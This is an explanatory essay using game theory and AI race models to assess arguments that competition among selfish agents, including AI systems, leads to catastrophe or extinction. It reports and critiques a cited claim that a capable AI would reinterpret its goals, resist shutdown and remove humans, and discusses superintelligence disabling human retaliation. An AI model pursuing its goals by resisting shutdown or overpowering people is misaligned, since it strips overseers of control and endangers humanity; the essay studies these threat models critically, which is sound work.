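# Selfishness, coordination and extinction risk from advanced AI

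## The argument and the games it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence think the main danger comes from competition. They argue that once agents who each pursue their own ends become powerful enough, they will together cause a catastrophe that none of them wants, possibly including the death of every human. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. The argument draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on older political thought about why people so often fail to show restraint when all of them would gain from it.

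Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Motive: each agent chooses whatever best serves its own goal.
2. Spillover: some choices that benefit the agent who makes them cost others more than that agent gains.
3. Capability: the more capable the agents, the larger those costs can grow.
4. No restraint: no law, agreement, fear of retaliation or need of other people's help holds the agents back enough.
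5. Conclusion: sufficiently capable agents will therefore cause a catastrophe.

Only the motive premise concerns what agents want. The premises about spillover, capability and the lack of restraint concern the agents' situation, which can change without any change in their character. For example, a factory owner who dumps waste in a river to save money may stop once the fine is large enough, while remaining just as greedy.

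The premises leave open who is harmed. If the agents are harmed, they will regret the outcome and have a reason to look for a way to avoid it. If the agents are AI systems and only people are harmed, the agents may not mind the catastrophe at all. Going from catastrophe (very large, lasting harm to humanity) to extinction also requires a separate argument.

Selfishness can enter the argument in three places. Companies and states that build AI may put profit or power ahead of everyone else's safety. AI systems may come to pursue goals that give no weight to people. And people may use an obedient AI to take what belongs to others. In each case, a selfish agent is one that gives no weight to others' interests except as means to its own goal, whatever that goal is. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems, and cared about people only because they supply its electricity, would be selfish in this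 sense.

An AI can be selfish without being misaligned, that is, without pursuing goals its designers or users did not intend. An AI that enriches a single selfish user at everyone else's expense is aligned with that user, and the two together act as one selfish agent. If a firm builds an AI to maximise profit and the AI instead values customers' welfare for its own sake, it is misaligned with the firm but not selfish. Even if engineers learned to make every AI do exactly what its user wants, users would be as selfish as before.

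### Equilibrium, dilemma and stag hunt

Game theorists show the simplest games in tables. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road.

| | Column keeps left | Column keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Row keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

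If both keep left, neither gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true if both keep right. A set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, though this game has two and both suit everybody.

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, studied a game whose only equilibrium is bad for both players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each freedom for confessing against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting.

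| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to know what Column wants. Column can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Any payoffs in the same order produce the same result. The players don't have to be greedy, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that agents who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not. Two charities with different but admirable aims could face the same problem.

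The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. In the story, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium here, since a hunter who leaves drops from 4 to 3. Hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium. Row's best choice depends on the probability p that Column hunts stag. Stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3 for certain, so Row should hunt stag only if p is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better at every value of p, even if Column is certain to cooperate.

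So it matters which game AI developers are playing. Suppose two developers each choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (holding capability to what safety work can support). If each would rather pace as long as the other does, they are in a stag hunt and need trust, which inspections or a long record of kept promises might provide. If each would rather race when the other paces, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the other to pace then only makes racing more tempting, so someone has to change the payoffs. In the dilemma above, a penalty of 3 for every defection would make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player did. Defecting would bring 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating would bring 3 and 0. If the penalty fell only on a player who defects against a cooperator, the dilemma would turn into a stag hunt, and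 the players would need trust.

Trust can be hard to justify when many people must cooperate. If a hunt needs all ten hunters and each decides independently, a hunter who turns up has a three-quarters chance of success only if each of the other nine is about 97 per cent likely to turn up. Still, the stag hunt has a good equilibrium, in which everyone cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics, such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, who object to treating the prisoner's dilemma as a general model of cooperation because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game. On their view, a group that really is in a prisoner's dilemma has a problem it cannot solve.

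### From Hobbes to Moloch

The idea is much older than the tables. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no government over them would live in a war of everyone against everyone. He named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Distrust matters most here. Hobbes thought that a few aggressors, or the fear of them, could make a whole population aggressive, because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and those who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, so they must strike first as well.

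Hobbes's way out was for each person to give up the right to do anything they please, provided the others do so too. Nobody should disarm alone and become prey. He put little faith in bare promises, because he thought they bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them. The philosopher Philip Pettit has pointed out that disarmament is especially hard because a lone holdout who keeps his weapons can do more than enjoy what others pay for, as someone who skips a tax does. He can subjugate everyone who gave theirs up and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

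Two of Hobbes's observations bear on powerful AI in opposite directions. He assumed that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear and a reason to bargain. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at virtually all tasks, might have neither. But Hobbes also observed that rivalry among the powerful does not always end in ruin. Kings, with no power above them, stand forever in the "posture of gladiators", yet they keep their subjects at work, so the misery of lawless individuals does not follow.

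In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Each member benefits whether or not they help, and one member's help makes almost no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that this has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*.

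The nickname leaves out Olson's exceptions. Groups can act if they are small, if someone coerces the members, or if contributors receive a separate reward. He later illustrated the effect of size in a dictionary entry, *Collective Action* (2008): in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. But two large firms have a strong reason to bargain with each other. Few companies and states are at the front of AI development, so they are closer to Olson's two firms than to his group of a million. He expected small groups to do something for their common good, though usually less than would be best for them. The billions of people who would suffer from a disaster are the kind of group he expected to stay unorganised.

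The image that most people now remember comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. The pasture is a commons, a shared resource that anyone can use and that overuse destroys. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps the whole profit, which Hardin wrote as nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and so does everyone else. The damage he does to the others is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the agent who causes it. Hardin observed that pollution is the same calculation in reverse, since people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out.

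Suppose n herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does total damage c, spread evenly among them. The owner's net gain is 1 − c/n and the group's is 1 − c, so whenever c lies between 1 and n, the owner gains while the group loses. With ten herdsmen and damage of 2, each extra animal leaves its owner 0.8 better off and the group 1 worse off overall. If all ten add an animal, each ends up 1 worse off.

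Once c rises above n, however, the owner's share of the damage exceeds his profit, and he is better off stopping. The trap therefore holds only if the harm falls mostly on others or the agent misjudges it. Human developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so this limit applies to them, provided they see the danger. An AI system that expected to survive would bear no share of the damage, so no value of c would stop it.

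Hardin also argued that whether an act is wrong depends on the situation. A plainsman who killed a bison, ate only the tongue and left the rest did no serious harm when bison were plentiful, but the same act is appalling when only a few thousand remain. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience because they favour people who ignore them. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which people already accept in the form of taxes and parking fines. The article's main purpose was to argue for restricting the "freedom to breed", though its pasture story is now better remembered. That story assumes that the herdsmen have made no rules for themselves, an assumption that Elinor Ostrom's later work on real commons challenged.

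Many people who write about AI call this family of problems Moloch, a name the blogger Scott Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines it as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can escape by acting alone. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) described how people competing for one thing can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else. Those who do so prosper, and their rivals must copy them or disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. Alexander thought that physical limits, spare resources and the need of businesses and politicians to please people had so far slowed this process, and that technology would erode all three. His essay thus connects the capability premise to the premise that nothing restrains the agents, because the same technological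 progress that increases the harm also removes the restraints on it.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume 100 per cent selfish behaviour, and that lowering the figure to 95 would do much to help niceness win. The effect depends on what the 5 per cent measures. If each player in the dilemma above gave the other's payoff a weight of 0.05, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth 3.15, while defecting against one would still be worth 5. If instead one agent in twenty were completely unselfish, the result would depend on whether that agent could punish or organise the other nineteen.

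### Unavoidable, or only more likely

The argument has a weak version and a strong one. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, gives the weak version, which is that intelligent agents acting rationally in their own interest can produce outcomes none of them wants, so making each AI system reliable is not enough to avoid every risk. These agents include developers, nations and the AI systems themselves. In this version, competition raises the risk by an unspecified amount.

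*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, the first chapter of the book *Driven to Extinction*, goes much further. It says others believe that capitalist incentives increase the risk of unsafe AI, but claims that these incentives "guarantee that the first AGI will be unsafe". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a machine that reasons better than humans in every domain. The chapter argues that a company that spends on safety will lose to one that does not, and that a state that holds back will lose to its rival. It adds that a treaty would only drive the research into secret laboratories, and that cheaper computing will eventually bring AGI within reach of small groups. It predicts that the resulting machine will reinterpret its goals, protect itself from shutdown and eventually remove people, because they are in its way or simply do not matter to it.

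Competition accounts for only the first half of that chain. The second half consists of claims about how any very capable AI would behave, and the author applies a version of them even to a benevolent AI. A developer with no rivals and unlimited time would still be in danger if those claims are true. If they are false, a race could produce a careless and harmful AI without causing extinction.

The first half of the argument also has a weakness, because it depends on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who was sure that the first AGI would kill its makers would see no benefit in building it first. The 5 in the table would become the worst payoff, and racing would make no sense even for a thoroughly selfish firm. Developers race because they doubt the danger, or because they think they would handle it better than a rival (formal race models include beliefs of this kind). The chapter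 contains a partial concession of this point, the observation that a developer can always answer a warning with "I think we're safe enough". But beliefs can change with evidence or after an accident, and the outcome is inevitable only if such changes could not prevent it.

A simpler objection is that showing that one path leads to disaster does not show that every other path is closed. The chapter describes a series of tendencies, which are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. If five independent steps are each 80 per cent likely, all five occur about 33 per cent of the time. That would be a terrible risk, but far from a guarantee. The author's own wording also sometimes falls short of certainty. A global moratorium is "effectively impossible" in one sentence but "highly unlikely" in the heading above it, and the chance of an aligned AGI is zero in one place but "vanishingly small"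 in another.

A defender of the strong version might argue that a risk that recurs every year will eventually come true, but this follows only if nobody reduces the risk fast enough. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, and over many centuries it falls towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent. Whether anyone can reduce the risk fast enough is still in dispute.

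The weak version avoids these objections, but it claims very little. It would be true even if competition raised the risk of extinction only from one in a million to two in a million, which is too small an increase to justify reorganising an industry. Anyone who uses it to justify drastic measures has to say how much the risk goes up, which depends heavily on how much more harm a selfish agent can do as it becomes more capable.

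## How greater capability changes what selfish behaviour can destroy

A selfish agent may do no lasting harm because it is too weak. Suppose five agents share a lake that starts with 100 fish, the most it can support. In each round they catch all they can, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If each agent can catch 8, they take 40 and leave 60, which is enough to refill the lake every round, so the stock never runs out. If each can catch 15, they take 75 and leave 25, which double to 50. In the second round they catch all 50.

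The agents are equally greedy in both cases, and only their nets differ. The better nets also leave them with fewer fish. Each agent catches 15 in the first round, 10 in the second and none after that, for a total of 25, while an agent who can catch only 8 per round has 32 after four rounds and can keep fishing.

The limit in this example is 10 fish each, and better nets do no harm as long as catches stay within it. If everyone catches 11, the stock shrinks slowly at first, with the rounds beginning at 100, 90, 70 and then 30 fish, and the fourth round is the last. Years in which greed did no harm are therefore poor evidence that slightly more capable agents will be harmless too.

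But harm grows with capability only if the power to take or destroy grows faster than the power to restore and protect. If the agents learned to breed fish as well as use nets, so that the stock quadrupled each round, they could catch 15 each for ever, because the remaining 25 would grow back to 100.

### When one agent is enough

No single agent could empty that lake quickly, but some technologies might let one agent cause ruin alone. The risk then depends heavily on the number of agents. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of causing ruin in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of ruin that year is about 9.5 per cent for 100 agents, 63 per cent for 1,000 and nearly 100 per cent for 10,000.

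*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this model to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. If each of these agents has a one in a thousand chance of doing so each year, the median survival time is about seven years with 100 agents and about 25 days with 10,000. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the model to agents with different probabilities. One agent with a yearly probability of one in a hundred adds about as much risk as ten agents at one in a thousand.

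In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom thinks it was luck that they turned out to be so hard to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

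Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and people have the usual wide range of motives. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

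| Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bombs | A few individuals or small groups | They want destruction, even at great cost to themselves |
| A safe first strike | A few powerful actors, mostly states | Attacking first pays, or waiting is too dangerous |
| Much worse global warming | A great many people | Each gains a little and adds a little to the harm |
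| A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Whoever runs it | Bad luck, which better coordination would not have prevented |

Ordinary self-interest drives only the first-strike and warming scenarios. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, the danger would come from people whom no punishment can deter. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Devastating civilisation might take one such person or hundreds, and in most of these cases half the group would still be enough.

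Well-meaning agents can face the same problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can act in a way that affects everyone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if doing so would be good overall, but makes some random error in judging this. The action is taken whenever the most optimistic member favours it, so the group takes harmful actions too often, an effect they called the unilateralist's curse.

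Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and each agent's error in estimating it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

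Both calculations assume that the agents choose independently. If 10,000 AI systems were copies of one model and always made the same choice, they would count as a single agent, and the yearly chance of ruin would be 0.1 per cent. But copying raises the risk when ruin requires many systems to fail together. If ten systems must fail at once, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the probability of ruin is one in ten billion when they fail independently and one in ten when they always fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns of such linked failures among institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure.

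The probability p can change too, because agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can demand stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when good and bad steps are equally common, each agent in a group of four should act only if it estimates the step's value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. In the example above, that threshold would cut the chance of a mistaken act from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

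The difficulty of the harmful act also matters. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled the release of a biological weapon as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. They found that the culprit is likely to be powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous, but that weak attackers quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

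Suppose a government and 1,000 amateurs all attempt an attack that takes four steps. The government has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step, and each amateur has a 5 per cent chance. The government then has a 6 per cent chance of success, while the chance that at least one amateur succeeds is 0.6 per cent. If the attack takes only two steps, those chances rise to 25 per cent and about 92 per cent. An AI system that completed two of the four steps for anyone who asked would therefore make the amateurs a greater danger than the government.

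In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects superintelligence to enable a small group to cause a catastrophe sooner than it otherwise could. He thinks the power such a system confers matters more than whether it obeys its operator, since an obedient system could serve a doomsday cult.

### When a shared loss holds an agent back

A herdsman on Hardin's pasture does better to stop adding animals once his own share of the damage exceeds his profit. Similarly, an agent facing a possible disaster does better to hold back if the risk it would add by going ahead, multiplied by what it would lose in the disaster, exceeds what it would gain. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, it does better to hold back only if going ahead would add more than one percentage point to the risk.

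This condition restrains a few large agents better than many small ones. Suppose a practice carries a total risk of 20 per cent, to which everyone who takes part contributes equally. With two agents, each adds ten percentage points of risk, so even a selfish agent would stop, because it expects to lose 100 for a gain of 10. With 1,000 agents, each adds only 0.02 points, for an expected loss to itself of 0.2, so they all go ahead. Together they gain 10,000 and lose 200,000 on average. With these figures, a selfish agent has no reason to stop once there are 20 or more agents.

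Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. But when only a few states have the power to cause a disaster, he thinks it could help greatly if even some of them became more peaceful.

How much risk an agent adds also depends on what the others do, because its restraint is useless if someone else causes the disaster anyway. Suppose that each of 100 agents would run an independent 2 per cent risk of ruin by going ahead, with the same gain and loss as before. If the others hold back, going ahead adds two percentage points to the risk, so holding back is better. If the other 99 go ahead, the chance that none of them causes ruin is only 14 per cent. The last agent then adds 2 per cent of 14 per cent, or about 0.3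 of a point, and does better by going ahead too. As in a stag hunt, everyone holding back and everyone going ahead are both equilibria. A race to build AI adds another temptation to go ahead, since a developer who holds back may lose the prize to a rival.

There is also a limit to what a selfish agent can lose, so a disaster that kills everyone is no worse for a completely selfish person than one that kills that person alone. The selfish reason for restraint therefore stays the same as the possible death toll rises from thousands to billions.

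New technology can even weaken that reason by protecting the attacker. During the Cold War, each superpower had nuclear submarines that the other could not find, so an attacker could expect devastating retaliation. Bostrom points out that an easy way to track submarines would have made a first strike much more tempting. The side that struck first would have had less to lose, even with bombs that were no more powerful.

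Agents can also misjudge the risk. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It reached 15 because the bomb contained a form of lithium that they had wrongly assumed would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### How capability can protect

The same progress that makes agents more dangerous can help people foresee harm, watch for it and defend against it. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts by the 10,000 agents described earlier. Each agent's yearly chance of causing ruin falls from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, and the yearly chance that at least one of them causes it falls from near certainty to 9.5 per cent. At that rate, civilisation would still be unlikely to last for more than a few decades.

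Bostrom describes a system of monitoring in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems look for preparations for mass destruction. If the cost fell to about $140 a person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. He does not claim that this would be desirable overall, and he leaves most of the objections aside. One objection is that a selfish government could use the system to make itself impossible to remove. Monitoring citizens also would not restrain a state that wanted to attack another state.

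The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Nielsen notes that a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and that long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This works only if a defence is possible, and Nielsen thinks some destructive technologies, such as self-replicating nanomachines, might be easy to make and very hard to stop.

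Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the simple claim that more capable AI means greater danger. They compare what AI systems can do with society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They add that control may remain adequate for a while even if AI capabilities grow faster than this ability, because safeguards can be stronger than needed. This is a better version of the capability premise, but there is no agreed way to measure either one.

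### Intelligence and cooperation among people

More intelligent agents might also be better at cooperating. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested this in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, running games with a total of 792 university students in Britain. The students took an intelligence test in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later, high and low scorers played in separate sessions, without knowing how the researchers had grouped them.

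In the main game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing again, and otherwise they moved on to new partners. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but as the session went on, the high scorers reached 80 to 90 per cent while the low scorers stayed at about 40 per cent.

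Proto and colleagues traced the gap mainly to mistakes. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra points immediately but lost them more later. The high scorers were not simply kinder, since both groups cooperated little when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, apart from one unusual session. Both groups also cooperated well in a repeated stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

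Cooperation was less secure between players with unequal scores. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), by the same researchers, studied 214 people and compared groups separated by score with mixed groups. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall, but high scorers earned less than they did among themselves and were slower to return to cooperation after a partner defected.

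In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) then showed players roughly how well their partners had scored. Among the 100 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced the higher scorer's odds of cooperating at the start by almost 80 per cent, or about 12.5 percentage points in probability.

These experiments count against the idea that cleverer agents are always more destructive, but they may not carry over to AI. The players had equal power, so anyone who defected could expect their partner to retaliate and couldn't take away the partner's ability to do so. A superintelligence might be able to take that ability away from people. It would also know that people were less capable, by a far wider margin than separated the students, and the disclosure experiment suggests that this knowledge could make it less cooperative.

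The high scorers also learned to cooperate by playing many games, but an irreversible disaster allows no second attempt. Their main advantage was sticking to a strategy that worked in the long run. An AI system with the same skill would defect just as consistently if defecting worked better. Researchers can now run such games with AI agents, which gives better evidence about how those agents behave than experiments with students do.

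### From catastrophe to extinction

Even a very large catastrophe would usually leave survivors. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. That would be more than a billion deaths, but about seven billion people would survive. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would still leave about eight million people alive.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that an argument that AI would cause human extinction must also explain how the harm would spread across the world, why people would fail to stop it, and why no group would survive and adapt. Each step needs its own evidence, because people live in scattered places and in very different conditions. They also distinguish extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, since people could remain alive in both cases. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional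 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers on AI risk seldom describe such steps concretely.

One difficulty for the argument is that a collapse can destroy the means of doing further harm. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear bombs, the destruction might end once society is too damaged for anyone to build another bomb. Extinction requires a cause that keeps working after human industry has failed and that reaches people on remote islands and in shelters. An AI system could be such a cause if it could run power stations and factories without human help and either set out to kill the survivors or made the planet uninhabitable for them.

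## Why developers may race toward a disaster they would share

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have kept competing to build more capable systems. A greedy person has as much reason as anyone to avoid being killed, so greed alone does not explain why they continue.

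*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model from which much of the later work starts. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts its safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. At full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of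 disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, so the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to a half, two teams choose complete safety.

### How a shared disaster can drop out of the decision

The teams in that model give up some safety but still weigh the disaster against the prize. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, Tan (2026) found that the size of the disaster may not matter once a race is under way.

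In Tan's model, two developers can each deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays an investment of I. With probability π the system is safe, and its value V is divided between the leader, who gets a share 1 − S, and the follower, who gets S. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. Their average payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

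Both lines contain (1 − π)D, because the follower suffers the disaster just as the leader does, so the term cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, or equivalently when V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). Tan calls this value the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on D.

Leading has a positive payoff in its own right only if V exceeds the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which does contain D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a developer there deploys even though it expects a loss.

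Suppose the investment is 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster costs each developer 1,000 and the follower gets no share. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 262.5. A system worth 100 lies between them. Leading yields 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while following yields −200. A developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy would therefore rather go first, because it loses 70 less. If the disaster cost 2,000, leading would yield −330 and following −400, so going first would still be better by 70.

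Tan also concludes that the suicide region widens as the disaster gets worse. Its width, the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, is 250 in this example and would be 500 if D doubled. (The paper's Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but the region does widen.) Developers would still deploy in the same cases, because the preemption threshold stays at 12.5, but more of those cases would be losing ones.

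The developers could also both wait, in which case each gets 0. That is better than the −130 from deploying first, so a developer does best to wait if its rival waits. If both rush to deploy, suppose each has an even chance of being first and so expects −165.

| | Column waits | Column deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 0, 0 | −200, −130 |
| Row deploys | −130, −200 | −165, −165 |

This is a stag hunt. Row does better to wait if it thinks Column is more than about 21 per cent likely to wait. If D is 2,000, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent. A worse disaster gives a developer a stronger reason to wait, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy, in which case the size of the disaster makes no difference to its choice.

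If the system is more valuable, with V at 300, a developer who deploys alone gets 30, compared with 0 if both wait. Each developer therefore deploys even when it is sure that the other would wait, and each ends up with an average of −85. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust cannot solve. It lasts until V reaches 512.5, where the two developers' combined payoff from deployment stops being negative.

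Tan considers the possibility of waiting but treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun. His comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back survives, so waiting is worth about zero and the threshold for a first strike rises with the harm a war would cause. With the figures above, the threshold would be 262.5 instead of 12.5. The weapons could be equally destructive in both cases, and the thresholds would differ only because of what a player expects to happen if it holds back.

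The probability of disaster always affects the preemption threshold, even when the cost of disaster does not. If the follower gets no share, the threshold is I/π. If π, the chance that the system is safe, were only 5 per cent, the threshold would be 200, and no developer would deploy a system worth 100 even to beat a rival. This weakens Tan's claim that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race by itself. Tan's reason is that the accident would only raise developers' estimates of the cost of disaster, D. But it could also lower their estimates of π, or persuade each of them that the other has become more cautious.

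Waiting also gives safety research more time. Tan assumes that π approaches 1 as research continues, with each extra month adding less than the one before. If a certain amount of research makes the system 80 per cent likely to be safe, twice as much makes it 96 per cent likely. The leader's expected payoff would then be 96 − 40 − 10, or 46, instead of −130. The follower would still expect to lose 40, but together they would expect to gain 6. In this example the project is worthwhile if the developers wait, but the race makes it happen too early.

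### Developers who think they are safer

Tan's cancellation requires the disaster to be equally likely whoever deploys. A developer may instead believe that its own system would be safe with probability π(self) and its rival's with a lower probability, π(rival). If the follower gets no share, leading is then better than following by:

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. A developer who puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent has a premium of 100 when D is 1,000. Leading still yields −130, but following now yields −300, so the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. A difference of one percentage point would cover the whole investment of 10, even if the system had no commercial value.

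Fear of disaster now speeds up the race, because the premium doubles when D doubles. A developer that also cared about other people's losses would set D higher, so unselfish developers might race harder than selfish ones if they distrusted their rivals. If two developers each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both have a reason to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their company as a safeguard against less careful or less trustworthy competitors.

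The premium can also be negative. A developer who thought its rival had the 80 per cent chance and it had the 70 per cent chance would expect −240 from leading and −200 from following, so it would let the rival go first. Even a developer convinced that it is the safest would prefer the 0 it gets if nobody deploys to the −130 it expects from leading, so the premium matters only if it believes that somebody will deploy soon.

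### When fear of disaster holds firms back

Deployment in Tan's model is a single irreversible step, but real companies can also slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this kind of race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. They asked when firms that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention.

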